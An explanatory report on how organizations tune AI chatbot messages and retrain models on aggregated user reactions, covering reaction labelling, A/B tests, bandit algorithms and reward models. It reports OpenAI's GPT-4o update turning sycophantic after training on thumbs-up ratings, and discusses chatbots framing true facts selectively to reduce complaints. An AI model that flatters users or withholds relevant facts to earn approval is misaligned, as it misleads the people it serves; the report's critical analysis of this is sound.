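# When deployers optimize AI messaging on aggregated user reactions

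## What the feedback loop is and who runs it

Companies, government departments, political campaigns and charities use AI chatbots to answer questions and deliver messages to the public. Most of these chatbots run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives, so it can write a new reply to almost any question. An organization that runs such a chatbot can usually keep the conversations, study how people respond, and adjust the chatbot accordingly. Advertisers and newspapers have long done something similar with slogans and headlines. But chatbot users reply in their own words, and the organization can change what thousands of them read the same day by editing a few lines of text.

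The cycle has four steps:

1. The chatbot sends a message to a user.
2. The organization records the reaction. The stored record of what the user and the AI wrote is the *conversation log*. Anything the user does that the organization counts as a response is a *reaction signal*: a thumbs-up, a reply, a click, or simply leaving.
3. Staff or software total the reactions of many users into a score.
4. The score changes what the chatbot says next, and the next users react to the new message.

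Many familiar products have the second step built in. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, catalogued 32 products that ask users to rate or comment on AI output, including ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus. They searched for products with feedback forms, so the count doesn't show how common such forms are. They also argue that the form is "not a neutral conduit". For example, a user who can only press thumbs-up or thumbs-down can't report that an answer was friendly but wrong.

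In an invented example, a city transit agency is raising its fare from $2.50 to $2.75, and its chatbot answers riders who ask why. Most of the new money will cover a budget shortfall, and the rest will go toward new trains. The model writes each reply afresh, so some replies emphasize the shortfall and others the trains. In the logs, riders are angry when the chatbot mentions the shortfall and calm when it mentions the trains, so the next version leads with the trains. Every sentence in the new version is true. Angry replies become rarer, and the agency's score goes up. Nobody has measured whether riders still know why they are paying more.

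### Who instructs the model and who trains it

Two organizations are often responsible for one chatbot. The *developer* builds and trains the language model. The *deployer* offers an AI system to users and decides its purpose, whether or not it also built the model. The transit agency is a deployer that bought its model from a developer. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT.

The EU AI Act distinguishes deployers from providers slightly differently. Under *Article 3*, a deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A transit agency that commissions a chatbot and launches it under its own brand could therefore be both a provider and a deployer, even though it didn't train the model. *Recital 13*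 states that public authorities count as deployers and that the use of a system may affect people other than the deployer.

The deployer's main tool is the *system prompt*, a block of instructions that the software places before the conversation and the model processes along with the user's messages. It can be as short as one sentence. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide for people who build on its Claude models, gives this complete example: "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python." The transit agency might use its prompt to tell the model to be courteous, to stick to fares and routes, and to begin with the new trains when someone asks about the fare rise. These instructions don't change the model itself. If the agency deletes the sentence about trains, the next conversation starts without it.

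Riders would probably never see that sentence. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, acknowledges that users may not know such instructions exist and may have different goals from whoever wrote them. (OpenAI calls the customer who builds on its model a "developer", who is usually the deployer in this report's terms.) Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) calls the same party the "operator" and gives the example of an airline whose system prompt forbids its chatbot to discuss the weather. Anthropic wants the model to comply, because a new employee would guess that the airline does not want to seem to be predicting delays. Operators may restrict and adjust the model in many such ways, but they may not turn it against users' basic interests, for example by having it withhold information in ways that damage those interests. An instruction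 to lead with the trains would probably be an acceptable adjustment, but it is less clear whether an instruction never to mention the shortfall would be.

Some deployers publish their instructions. Anthropic posts the prompts for its own Claude app on its *System prompts* page and updates them periodically. Those prompts do not apply to products that customers build on the model, so a transit agency's prompt stays private unless the agency publishes it.

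Training changes the model itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. The company starts with a model that has already learned from general text and trains it further on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, or training by feedback. The model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them, and an update slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model that determine its output, making highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The ratings combine several signals, including whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the weight of each signal shapes the model's final behavior. Often a second model, the reward model, supplies ratings by predicting how people would react.

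This makes the results of training much harder to inspect than a prompt. Anyone with access to the transit agency's system prompt can find the line about trains and delete it. If training has instead made a model prone to soothing explanations, that tendency is spread across a vast number of weights, which aren't labelled by what they do.

### Three ways a score changes the message

In the most familiar version of the loop, staff read the logs, decide what went wrong, and rewrite the system prompt or the approved material the chatbot draws its answers from. Someone at the transit agency has to read the angry replies and choose to put the trains first, and a colleague could object.

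Software can take over much of that work. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) includes instructions for a language model that reads the logs. The model receives a user's question, the first answer and the user's later comments, then reports whether the user was satisfied and writes rules for answering better. A system like this could produce the advice to lead with the trains without any employee having thought of it.

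In an *A/B test*, the deployer randomly assigns users different versions of a message and uses their reactions to choose between them. The transit agency could write one explanation that opens with the shortfall and another that opens with the trains, then keep whichever draws fewer complaints. Staff still write the versions and choose the measure, but they don't need to understand why one version does better.

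With retraining, developers use the reactions to update the model itself. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) describes a medical assistant in live use whose makers learn from stored conversations, recalibrate the reward model and train the assistant again. They then compared the new model with its predecessor in a four-week A/B test on real traffic, so in practice retraining and A/B testing are used together. The stated aim is to keep up with "evolving user behaviors and new business needs". Including business needs means that the score reflects the deployer's wishes as well as users' reactions.

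The routes differ in speed. *Civil Society in the Loop* (2025), which concerns a tool for monitoring the messaging app Telegram, recommends checking any change before release. After that check, a revised prompt can take effect at once, while a retrained model may need a staged rollout or an A/B test. OpenAI used both routes in the spring of 2025. It retrained its GPT-4o model with an added signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, tested the result on a small number of users, and completed the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users. According to OpenAI, staff changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday the company began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours.

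How user reactions can change a chatbot depends on who holds the conversation logs and who controls the model. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about public services, runs on Anthropic's Claude. According to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), a privacy notice for people testing the chatbot, the government stores their conversations for 12 months and uses analytics to improve the service. Anthropic trains the model separately and has no access to the data. The government can therefore change its prompt or search system in response to complaints, but Anthropic cannot use them to retrain Claude. A company that both develops and deploys a model can use reactions to retrain it, unless the company sets up its own restrictions.

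### Totals over many users and one user's preferences

The loop differs from personalization, in which a chatbot adapts to one user. A rider who asks for short answers and gets them has steered the chatbot directly. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, points out that a change requested inside a chat does not carry over to the next user. Some products now keep such preferences between sessions, but only for the user who set them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists memory and custom instructions as product features separate from the model.

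When a feedback loop runs on totals, some people's reactions change what other people read. The riders who got angry on Monday change what a different rider reads on Friday, and Friday's rider may have wanted the budget figures. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public account of the flattery problem, OpenAI conceded that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". A deployer can also sort people into groups and total each group separately, which is a middle option between totaling everyone's reactions together and adapting to each person.

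### Ordinary uses

Deployers mostly use logs for maintenance, and GOV.UK Chat is a well-documented case. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how its data scientists read conversations and failed answers to find where the system breaks down, and work with content designers and subject specialists to fix it. The fixes include changes to the system prompt. The team does not allow itself to patch individual questions, because an improvement has to work across hundreds of thousands of pages of guidance.

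One such repair followed a web trial with 10,136 people. Some asked questions too ambiguous for the chatbot to answer with confidence, so they got no answer. The team then let the chatbot ask a clarifying question, as the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes. Kowalczyk's *'Active listening' for chat interfaces* reports a related lesson from the logs of another system connected to GOV.UK content, which could misread what people needed and lead them to a dead end when it answered straight away.

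A service that ignored such evidence would be a poor one. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) reports that by May 2026, within weeks of a quiet release, more than 7,800 people had asked GOV.UK Chat over 15,000 questions, with the strongest demand for answers on tax, driving and transport, and benefits. A wrong answer about a benefit can cost someone money. The transit agency might likewise find from its logs that its chatbot is quoting last year's student discount.

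The British version of the loop stays on track largely because of how the team scores changes. It uses six criteria: whether answers stick to the published guidance, address the question, are accurate, are complete, and avoid inappropriate or inaccurate content that could embarrass the government, and whether the system performs consistently. Accuracy doesn't depend on the user's reaction, so an answer about a tax bill can be accurate even if the reader is furious. A change should improve at least one criterion without making another worse.

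### What the score stands for

The transit agency's score has no such anchor. It counts calm replies, and calm is at best a *proxy*, something measured in place of what the agency cares about. The agency could be trying to measure at least three things. One is understanding, which it could check by asking riders afterwards why the fare went up. Another is approval, for which calm replies and thumbs-up ratings are reasonable evidence. A third is use, meaning how many people consult the chatbot and how often they return.

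Approval, use and how well riders are informed can differ even in a small exchange. The answer that leads with the trains may win more approval while leaving riders with a worse idea of where their money goes. A muddled answer can increase use because riders have to ask again, while a session that ends after one clear reply is recorded as short.

Measuring usage, answer quality and satisfaction separately takes extra work. When GOV.UK Chat ran inside the government's app, the Government Digital Service tracked usage for all 641 testers and reviewed the quality of answers to 1,338 questions, but its survey on usefulness and satisfaction drew only 45 responses. The team also had to choose between measures, because testers were more satisfied with faster answers, but the newest models were more capable and slower. It put accuracy first and accepted an average wait of 10.7 seconds, though a team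 judged on satisfaction alone might well have chosen a faster model.

Weisenthal gives a medical example with higher stakes. Suppose a chatbot advises people on whether to take statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Its engineers can train it to maximize the average user's satisfaction with the answer, but that differs from what a patient needs, which is the choice that best balances heart attacks and strokes avoided against side effects. If the people whose ratings trained the chatbot mostly preferred diet and exercise, it would tend to recommend those, however well statins work. Engineers can get satisfaction ratings almost immediately, while they might have to follow patients for ten years to learn about their hearts. This difference largely explains why deployers use proxies such as satisfaction.

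Developers have said what they think the score should serve. OpenAI says it intends to optimize responses for user benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Anthropic warns that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests to their long-term detriment. Neither statement includes a way to measure benefit, and conversation logs don't record whether users benefited.

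If the agency wants riders to understand the fare rise and has mistaken calm for understanding, a better proxy would help. But if it only wants riders to stay calm, the score already measures what the agency wants, and the conflict is between the agency and its riders.

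## Measuring reactions and choosing between messages

Users give some reactions explicitly, by pressing thumbs-up, picking a star rating or tapping an emoji, such as the heart that Meta has used as a training signal. Other signals come from behavior, such as whether the user keeps talking, asks for a new version of the answer, or leaves. Deployers can also use software to estimate from the user's next message whether the last answer pleased them.

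Explicit signals are the easiest to interpret, but they are scarce. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 software engineers at Google who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. Every answer had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but the engineers pressed them on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

Behavioral signals cover nearly everyone, but the same behavior can mean opposite things. A rider may close the transit agency's chatbot window after getting a clear answer or after giving up. In the Google logs, conversations with a negative tone lasted about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive ones and 4 for neutral ones. A deployer that treated long conversations as a sign of engagement would have given the highest scores to conversations with struggling users.

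Users coming back weeks later is probably a better sign that a product is useful, though a coarse one. Nam and colleagues compared the tone of each engineer's messages in one four-week period with whether that engineer used the assistant at all in the next, and found a correlation of 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When someone doesn't return, the deployer can't tell which answer drove them away.

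### Labelling the user's next message

Inferring reactions from text gives a deployer far more to count. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, did this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and a chatbot. They gave a language model the user's earlier message, the chatbot's answer and the user's next message, and asked it to place the user's reaction on a five-level scale. These are the levels, with invented examples from the transit agency:

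| Level | Reaction | What a rider might write next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejection | "That's not what I asked." |
| 2 | Correction | "You gave me last year's student fare." |
| 3 | Neutral or unclear | "When does the last bus leave?" |
| 4 | Positive engagement | "That's helpful. Does it cover day passes too?" |
| 5 | Clear satisfaction | "Thanks, that answers it." |

The labelling instructions require strong evidence. The model shouldn't infer satisfaction just because the user continues with the topic, and it should choose level 3 when unsure. Most messages are labelled level 3. In a simpler three-way trial on 10,000 messages, the model labelled 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. The researchers inspected 200 of these by hand and found that the positive and negative labels were mostly right. Of the neutral messages, 86% were new requests unrelated to the previous answer.

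Before discarding the neutral messages, Peng and colleagues tried to capture hidden approval by relabelling as positive any that were close in meaning to a positive message within two turns. This added about 12,300 positive examples, an increase of 29%. The evidence for this step is weak because they checked the assumption behind it on only 20 cases, and it held in 90% of them.

They also found a systematic error. When a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, the user often complains, which looks like evidence of a bad answer. A second check by the labelling model corrected 572 of these cases, about 0.3% of the final 186,000 labels. The researchers then trained a reward model on the labels and tested whether it scored a proper refusal above an answer that should not have been given. It did so 90.4% of the time with the correction and 28.5% without it.

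The reward model turns the labels into a single score. With neutral messages gone, four levels remain, which the researchers renumber from 1 to 4. For any new answer, the reward model estimates the probability that the reaction *y* will be above each level, and adds up the results:

$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

If those probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the answer scores 2.6. On a benchmark designed to catch models that rate an attractive style above a correct answer, the larger version of this reward model chose correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of the eight conventional reward models tested. It did worse than most of those eight on another benchmark, but the first result shows that the labels contain information about the quality of answers.

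But these labels don't always record what users thought. If the user's message is unclear, the instructions allow the labelling model to rate the answer itself, marking a good one as level 4 or a bad one as level 1. A deployer would be mistaken to count that rating as a user's reaction. Peng and colleagues don't report how many labels were assigned this way.

Work by Nam and colleagues gives a rough idea of how accurate such labelling is. They used a general-purpose sentiment prompt and found positive or negative feeling in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as the thumbs buttons recorded. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and their labels matched 85% of the software's negative labels, 75% of its neutral ones and 69% of its positive ones. If a quarter of all the turns labelled neutral did carry some feeling, the software missed more reactions than it found, but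 the sample of 50 neutral turns is too small to settle that. The software also labelled pasted error messages as anger until the researchers added a step to remove them.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) uses a language model to detect narrower behaviors in the user's next message, such as checking a claim or challenging it. A person reviewed 200 flagged cases of each behavior and judged 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels correct. Reviewing flagged cases doesn't show how many the model missed. Users may also look a claim up elsewhere and come back apparently convinced, and logs don't record that checking directly.

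The definition of satisfaction can matter as much as the accuracy of the labels. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a model to rate ChatGPT interactions as good, bad or unknown from what the user wrote next. By July 2025, good interactions were more than four times as common as bad ones, whereas in the WildChat trial negative messages outnumbered positive ones 17 to 1. The two groups of users differed, but it is hard to believe they differed that much. OpenAI has not disclosed its labelling prompt. According to a Thoughtful Technologist blog post about the study, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, people who labelled interaction quality by hand hardly agreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.13 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The two Google raters reached 0.72 on the simpler question of tone.

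For this reason, "80% of our users are satisfied" means little without the labelling instructions. A month-to-month change in the score is more informative, provided the labelling method and the things users ask about have stayed the same.

### Sorting conversations by topic

The overall score depends partly on what people use the AI for. In the ChatGPT data, conversations involving self-expression, such as greetings, role-play and personal reflection, had more than seven good interactions for every bad one, while those involving images and other media had only 1.7. If more people came to chat and fewer came to make pictures, the overall score would rise even if no answers improved. Deployers therefore need to know what each conversation was about.

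One approach is to write a list of topics and have a model assign every conversation to one, which is what Chatterji and colleagues did with 24 categories. This only finds topics that someone thought to list. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find topics nobody had listed. It works in five steps:

1. A language model summarizes each conversation in a short phrase, such as the task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. The system also records simple facts such as the number of turns.
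2. Another model converts each summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. An algorithm called k-means groups the embeddings. It starts with a set number of center points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
4. A language model reads examples from each group and writes a title and description.
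5. The system arranges thousands of small groups under a few dozen broad headings, which analysts can browse on a map.

To test Clio, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio put 94% of them under the right heading, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy is probably lower on real conversations, which wander more. The researchers estimated that analyzing 100,000 conversations would cost only $48.81.

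Anthropic used Clio to study how people use Claude and to catch abuse, including a network of automated accounts producing search engine spam. Analysts can color the map by any recorded attribute, such as the share of requests that Claude refused. Another deployer could color a similar map by the share of angry replies. The transit agency might find that its complaints come mainly from riders asking about transfers, a topic its staff had never thought to track.

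Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts, because a description of a very small group could identify someone. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's summaries, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of such a cutoff. Anthropic audited 5,000 conversations and found no private data in the final descriptions. The cutoff can also hide problems that affect few people. If only 30 riders in wheelchairs complained that the chatbot sent them to a station without an elevator, their complaint could be missing from Clio's results.

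### What silence hides

Most users never say what they thought of an answer. To collect these reactions, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThoughtTrace*, recruited 1,058 people online to chat with AI models about tasks of their own choosing. During the chats, participants wrote private notes on why they sent each message and how they felt about each answer.

About 72% of the private reactions were plain approval, so most silent users in this study were content. But the private notes contained 1,000 instances of dissatisfaction, while the users' messages in the same conversations revealed only 450. People usually continued with their task whatever they thought of the answer. Three leading models tried to guess the private reaction from the conversation and the user's next message, but their guesses averaged only 2.54 on a similarity scale from 1 to 5. Writing the notes may have sharpened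 people's opinions, as the researchers acknowledge, so ordinary users might have fewer hidden complaints.

Missing reactions would do less harm if the people who react were typical. Suppose that 1,000 riders use the transit chatbot and 700 are satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied riders press thumbs-up and 5% of the dissatisfied ones press thumbs-down, the agency gets 7 thumbs-up and 15 thumbs-down. Its measured approval rate is 32%, when the true figure is 70%. If the agency then redesigns the buttons and satisfied riders become twice as likely to press one, measured approval rises to 48%, even though the number of satisfied riders hasn't changed.

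More data doesn't fix this, since a million riders with the same habits would produce the same 32%. Asking a random sample of users would help if enough of them replied. Hearing from more people also helps. Peng and colleagues found that reward models trained on the same amount of data performed better when that data came from ten times as many users.

### Comparing two versions

Lopsided ratings are less of a problem when a deployer compares two messages. If it assigns users to versions at random, each version should get a similar mix of contented, angry and silent people. A difference in the totals could then come from the message or from chance, and a standard statistical test helps to tell them apart.

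Call the share of conversations with a thumbs-up *p*<sub>A</sub> for version A and *p*<sub>B</sub> for version B, and the numbers of conversations *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub>. With *p* as the share for both versions combined, the formula is:

$$z = \frac{p_B - p_A}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_A} + \frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}$$

The denominator is the *standard error*, the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce. Suppose the transit agency runs 20,000 conversations on each version. Version A opens with the budget shortfall and gets 1,000 thumbs-up, or 5.0%. Version B opens with the new trains and gets 1,120, or 5.6%. The combined share is 5.3%, which gives a standard error of about 0.22 percentage points. The gap is 0.6 points, so *z* is about 2.7. If riders liked the two versions equally, a gap this large would appear in fewer than 1 in 100 tests. Many deployers accept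 any *z* above 1.96, which corresponds to 1 in 20.

The calculation assumes that conversations are independent. If some riders have ten conversations each, the agency should assign riders rather than conversations to versions, and count riders.

Version B got 120 more thumbs-up than the other version, but more than 94% of conversations with each version got none. Even if this result is sound, it is only evidence of approval, and doesn't show whether riders understand or believe the explanation, or would still approve after seeing the budget.

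The agency could test understanding directly, but probably with much less data. Suppose 400 riders per version answer a follow-up question about the fare, and 60% of those who saw version A get it right, against 54% for version B. That drop is ten times the gain in thumbs-up, yet *z* is only about 1.7, so by the usual standard the agency would report no significant difference. Signals that are easy to collect arrive in huge numbers and can be estimated precisely, while data on the measures that matter more is often too sparse to outweigh them. A change that serves users badly can therefore pass an A/B test, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

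### Shifting users while the test runs

An A/B test gives half the users the worse version until it ends. A *bandit* algorithm reduces that share by moving users toward the version that is doing better. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, because a gambler facing several machines has to choose between playing the one that has paid best so far and trying the others.

A common method is *Thompson sampling*. Take the two fare explanations again, with only a few riders so far:

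1. For each version, the algorithm keeps a range of plausible approval rates. At first every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible.
2. Ten riders see each version. Two like the one that opens with the shortfall, and five like the one that opens with the trains. The ranges now average 25% and 50%, but they are still wide and they overlap.
3. When the next rider arrives, the algorithm draws one rate at random from each range and shows the version with the higher draw. If it draws 31% for the shortfall and 46% for the trains, the rider sees the trains. If it draws 38% and 35%, the rider sees the shortfall.
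4. The rider's reaction updates the range for the version shown, and the algorithm repeats the process with the next rider.

Each range is a beta distribution whose parameters are the number of likes plus one and the number of non-likes plus one. That gives Beta(3, 9) for the shortfall version and Beta(6, 6) for the trains version. The draw for the trains version is higher about 91% of the time, so after only 20 reactions, roughly nine in ten new riders will see it. If the shortfall version did poorly with its first ten riders by chance, the algorithm will eventually correct the error, but slowly, because so few people now see that version.

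A *contextual* bandit also uses what the deployer knows about each person. It might estimate separate approval rates for commuters and occasional visitors, and favor the message about the trains for one group and the message about the shortfall for the other. The deployer then has a rule for deciding who gets which message, instead of a single winning message.

### A test in Kenya and Nigeria

Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2022), in *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria*, ran a contextual bandit through a chatbot on Facebook Messenger. They wanted to find messages that would make people less willing to share false COVID-19 cures without discouraging them from sharing true information.

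Each participant saw two true and two false posts and said whether they would share each one publicly on their timeline or privately through Messenger. The chatbot then assigned a treatment. Some people got a message, such as a nudge to think about accuracy or Facebook's tips for spotting false news. Some saw warning labels or related articles attached to false posts. After that, everyone judged four new posts.

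The researchers combined the answers into one score:

$$Y = -M + 0.5\,T$$

*M* is the number of times a participant agreed to share a false post, and *T* is the number of times they agreed to share a true one. Someone who agreed to share one false post and two true ones scores zero. The score is still a proxy, since it records what people said they would do, but its designers had to state openly how much harm from false posts they would accept in exchange for the benefit of true ones.

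The first stage had 4,761 participants and 40 combinations of treatments. After each batch of participants, the algorithm re-estimated how well every treatment worked for people with given characteristics. It then set each new person's chance of getting a treatment to the probability that it was the best one for someone like them. The researchers also set a minimum chance so that no treatment disappeared completely, and they weighted the data to correct for some treatments having been given to more people than others.

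Adaptive assignment produced little benefit for the people in the first stage. Their average score was −0.445, and the researchers estimated that random assignment would have produced −0.456, a difference well within the range of chance. They suggest that the algorithm may have favored weak treatments early, before it had enough data. A deployer with millions of users would have more time to recover from that, but the experiment is a reason not to assume that an adaptive test will beat a simple one.

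In the second stage, the researchers ran a conventional experiment, testing the most promising treatments on 10,531 new people with fixed and equal chances of assignment. Without any treatment, people were willing to share 46.6% of false posts. The accuracy nudge lowered that by 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 4.2 points. The rate was 2.0 points lower with Facebook's tips, but that difference could have been due to chance. Fact-check labels and related articles had been the best of their type in the first stage, but neither had a detectable effect in the second.

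Matching messages to people gave mixed results. A rule that chose among four messages did no better than giving everyone the accuracy nudge. A simpler rule, which chose only between the nudge and Facebook's tips, reduced willingness to share false posts by 3.3 points, one point more than the nudge alone. It gave the tips to about a fifth of participants, who on average had lower digital literacy. The researchers had not registered this second rule in advance, so the result needs to be replicated. They also note that participants knew they were in a study and may have given the answers they thought were wanted.

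### Ways a test can mislead

Few commercial tests have a second stage with new people, so several common mistakes go unnoticed. One is stopping as soon as the result looks good. The 1-in-20 standard applies only if the analyst checks the data once, at a time fixed beforehand. If two versions are equally good and the analyst checks ten times, stopping at the first *z* beyond 1.96 in either direction, the chance of a false winner rises to about 19%. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Marketers Are Doing Wrong in Data Analytics* describes research on this kind of misuse, called "p-hacking", which found that 57% of marketers were analyzing their data incorrectly.

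Statisticians have developed methods that stay valid however often someone checks the results. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) applies one to the Kenya and Nigeria data. The method starts with eight options, each giving everyone the same treatment or none, and drops an option once the evidence rules it out as the best. After 15,292 people, three options were left: the accuracy nudge, Facebook's tips, and asking people to make a pledge. A deployer that wanted a single winner would have had to pick one of the three on weak evidence.

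Testing many versions creates a different problem. Suppose the transit agency tries 40 explanations on 1,000 riders each, and all 40 have a true thumbs-up rate of 5%. By luck alone, the best of them will typically score about 6.5%, and the agency will report a 30% improvement that doesn't exist. Even when some versions really are better, the winner's score tends to be too high because winning depends partly on luck. Retesting the winner on new users, as Offer-Westort and colleagues did, reveals the exaggeration.

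Tests can also be too short. The riders who write in during the first week of a fare rise are probably angrier than those who write a month later, and an explanation that calms the first group may do nothing for the second. A short test also misses slow damage. Riders may feel misled by the trains-first answer when the budget becomes public, long after the agency has counted the ratings.

The last problem affects tests that compare two ads on an advertising platform. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, explain that platforms keep choosing an audience for each ad during the test, so the ads reach different mixes of people. They call this *divergent delivery*. The advertiser can't see the mixes and can't tell whether an ad won because of its content or its audience. The paper includes a demonstration from a test they ran on a major ad platform.

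The distortion can reverse a result. Say the transit agency advertises its chatbot with two ads, and ad B does better with both groups of riders. It gets clicks from 11% of commuters and 3% of occasional riders, compared with 10% and 2% for ad A. But the platform happens to show ad A to an audience that is 80% commuters, and ad B to one that is 80% occasional riders. Ad A's overall click rate is then 8.4% and ad B's is 4.6%, so the agency drops the better ad.

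Academics have made the same mistake, and Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025) criticize their own field of marketing research for it in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) says such tests can be useful but argues against presenting their results as if they came from balanced experiments.

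A deployer can avoid divergent delivery by assigning the versions itself. The Kenya and Nigeria researchers recruited participants through Facebook ads, so Facebook influenced who took part. But the random assignment happened later, inside the chatbot, so Facebook didn't affect who got which message.

### Agents that run the next test

Until recently, people decided what to test next. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes over most of this work for product recommendations in the shopping section of the app run by Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. An AI agent searches a record of past experiments, proposes a change with specific settings, reads the results of the live test, and proposes the next change. Human experts can block a proposal that might endanger the system, but they don't edit it or judge whether it is likely to succeed.

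In one deployment the agent ran five rounds in eight days, each on 10% of real traffic with a control group of the same size. The fifth version raised the total value of goods sold by 4.8%, with an interval from 2.4% to 7.3%. Human experts had taken 14 days and ten rounds to reach 2.7%, with an interval from −0.2% to 5.6%. The agent was clearly faster, but the two intervals overlap, so its result may not have been better. Each round lasted only one or two days, and the 4.8% gain is the best of five results. Jiang and colleagues don't report a retest, so the true gain could well be smaller.

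The agent scores each version by the total gain in its target measures, minus a penalty if any of several *guardrail* measures falls. At Kuaishou the guardrails were viewing time, sales through live video, and total sales and orders across the platform. These all matter to the company, but none of them measures whether customers were glad they bought something. Orders rose by only about 1% in the winning version, which could have been chance, so most of the extra money probably came from more expensive purchases.

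Product recommendations are easier to tune than conversation, because an agent can adjust a few numerical settings and count the sales. But language models can already write alternative replies, label reactions and turn logs into new instructions, so an agent that tunes chatbot messages would mostly combine existing parts. If the transit agency installed one, with complaints as the target and response time as the guardrail, the chatbot could stop mentioning the budget shortfall in its fare explanation within a week. To prevent that, the staff would have to add riders' understanding of the fare rise as a guardrail, and pay for surveys to measure it.

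## Retraining the model on user reactions

A company that controls its language model can retrain it, as well as rewrite its prompts, to produce responses that people react to more favorably. Meta has described two such projects in detail. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of Meta AI, its general assistant, to earn more heart reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how it trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

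One round of retraining usually goes like this:

1. The developer collects responses from the conversation logs, along with the reaction each one got.
2. It trains a reward model to predict those reactions.
3. It trains the chatbot's language model by reinforcement learning, with the reward model scoring each new response, often over thousands of updates.
4. It compares the new model with the current one in an A/B test on live users.
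5. If the results are good, it releases the new model, whose conversations supply the logs for the next round.

The reward model is necessary because users react only to responses they have seen, while training has to score huge numbers of new ones.

### Turning reactions into a training target

The method for training a reward model depends on the data. If someone has compared two responses to the same message and chosen one, developers generally use the *Bradley-Terry loss*, which comes from a 1952 method for ranking things by paired comparisons:

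$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *x* is the conversation so far, *y*<sub>c</sub> is the chosen response, *y*<sub>r</sub> is the rejected one, and *r* is the reward model's score. The function σ converts the difference between the two scores into a predicted probability that the person would choose *y*<sub>c</sub> over *y*<sub>r</sub>. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss. If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the predicted probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so a single score can't be interpreted on its own.

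Ordinary users rarely see two responses side by side. They see one and either react or don't, which calls for a *binary* loss:

$$L = -\big[s\log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)\big]$$

In this formula, *s* is 1 if the user reacted and 0 if not, and *p* is the predicted probability of a reaction. If the reward model gives a response a 2% chance of a heart, the loss is 3.9 when the user sends one and 0.02 when they don't. This loss works with any reaction that a deployer can log, but it counts silence as a negative even when the user was content.

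Few developers train toward reactions alone. They typically add several scores together, each with a weight, and subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting model:

$$J = w_1 R_{\text{helpful}} + w_2 R_{\text{safe}} + w_3 R_{\text{reaction}} - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Each *R* is the average score of the model's responses on one objective, and the weights *w* set how much each objective counts. The last term is the *KL divergence*, which measures how much the probabilities of responses differ between the new model π and the starting model π<sub>0</sub>. It is zero if the two models behave identically. β sets the size of the penalty for a given difference. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on responses like those of the starting model, and its predictions are less reliable for unfamiliar ones.

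### When a higher score means a worse response

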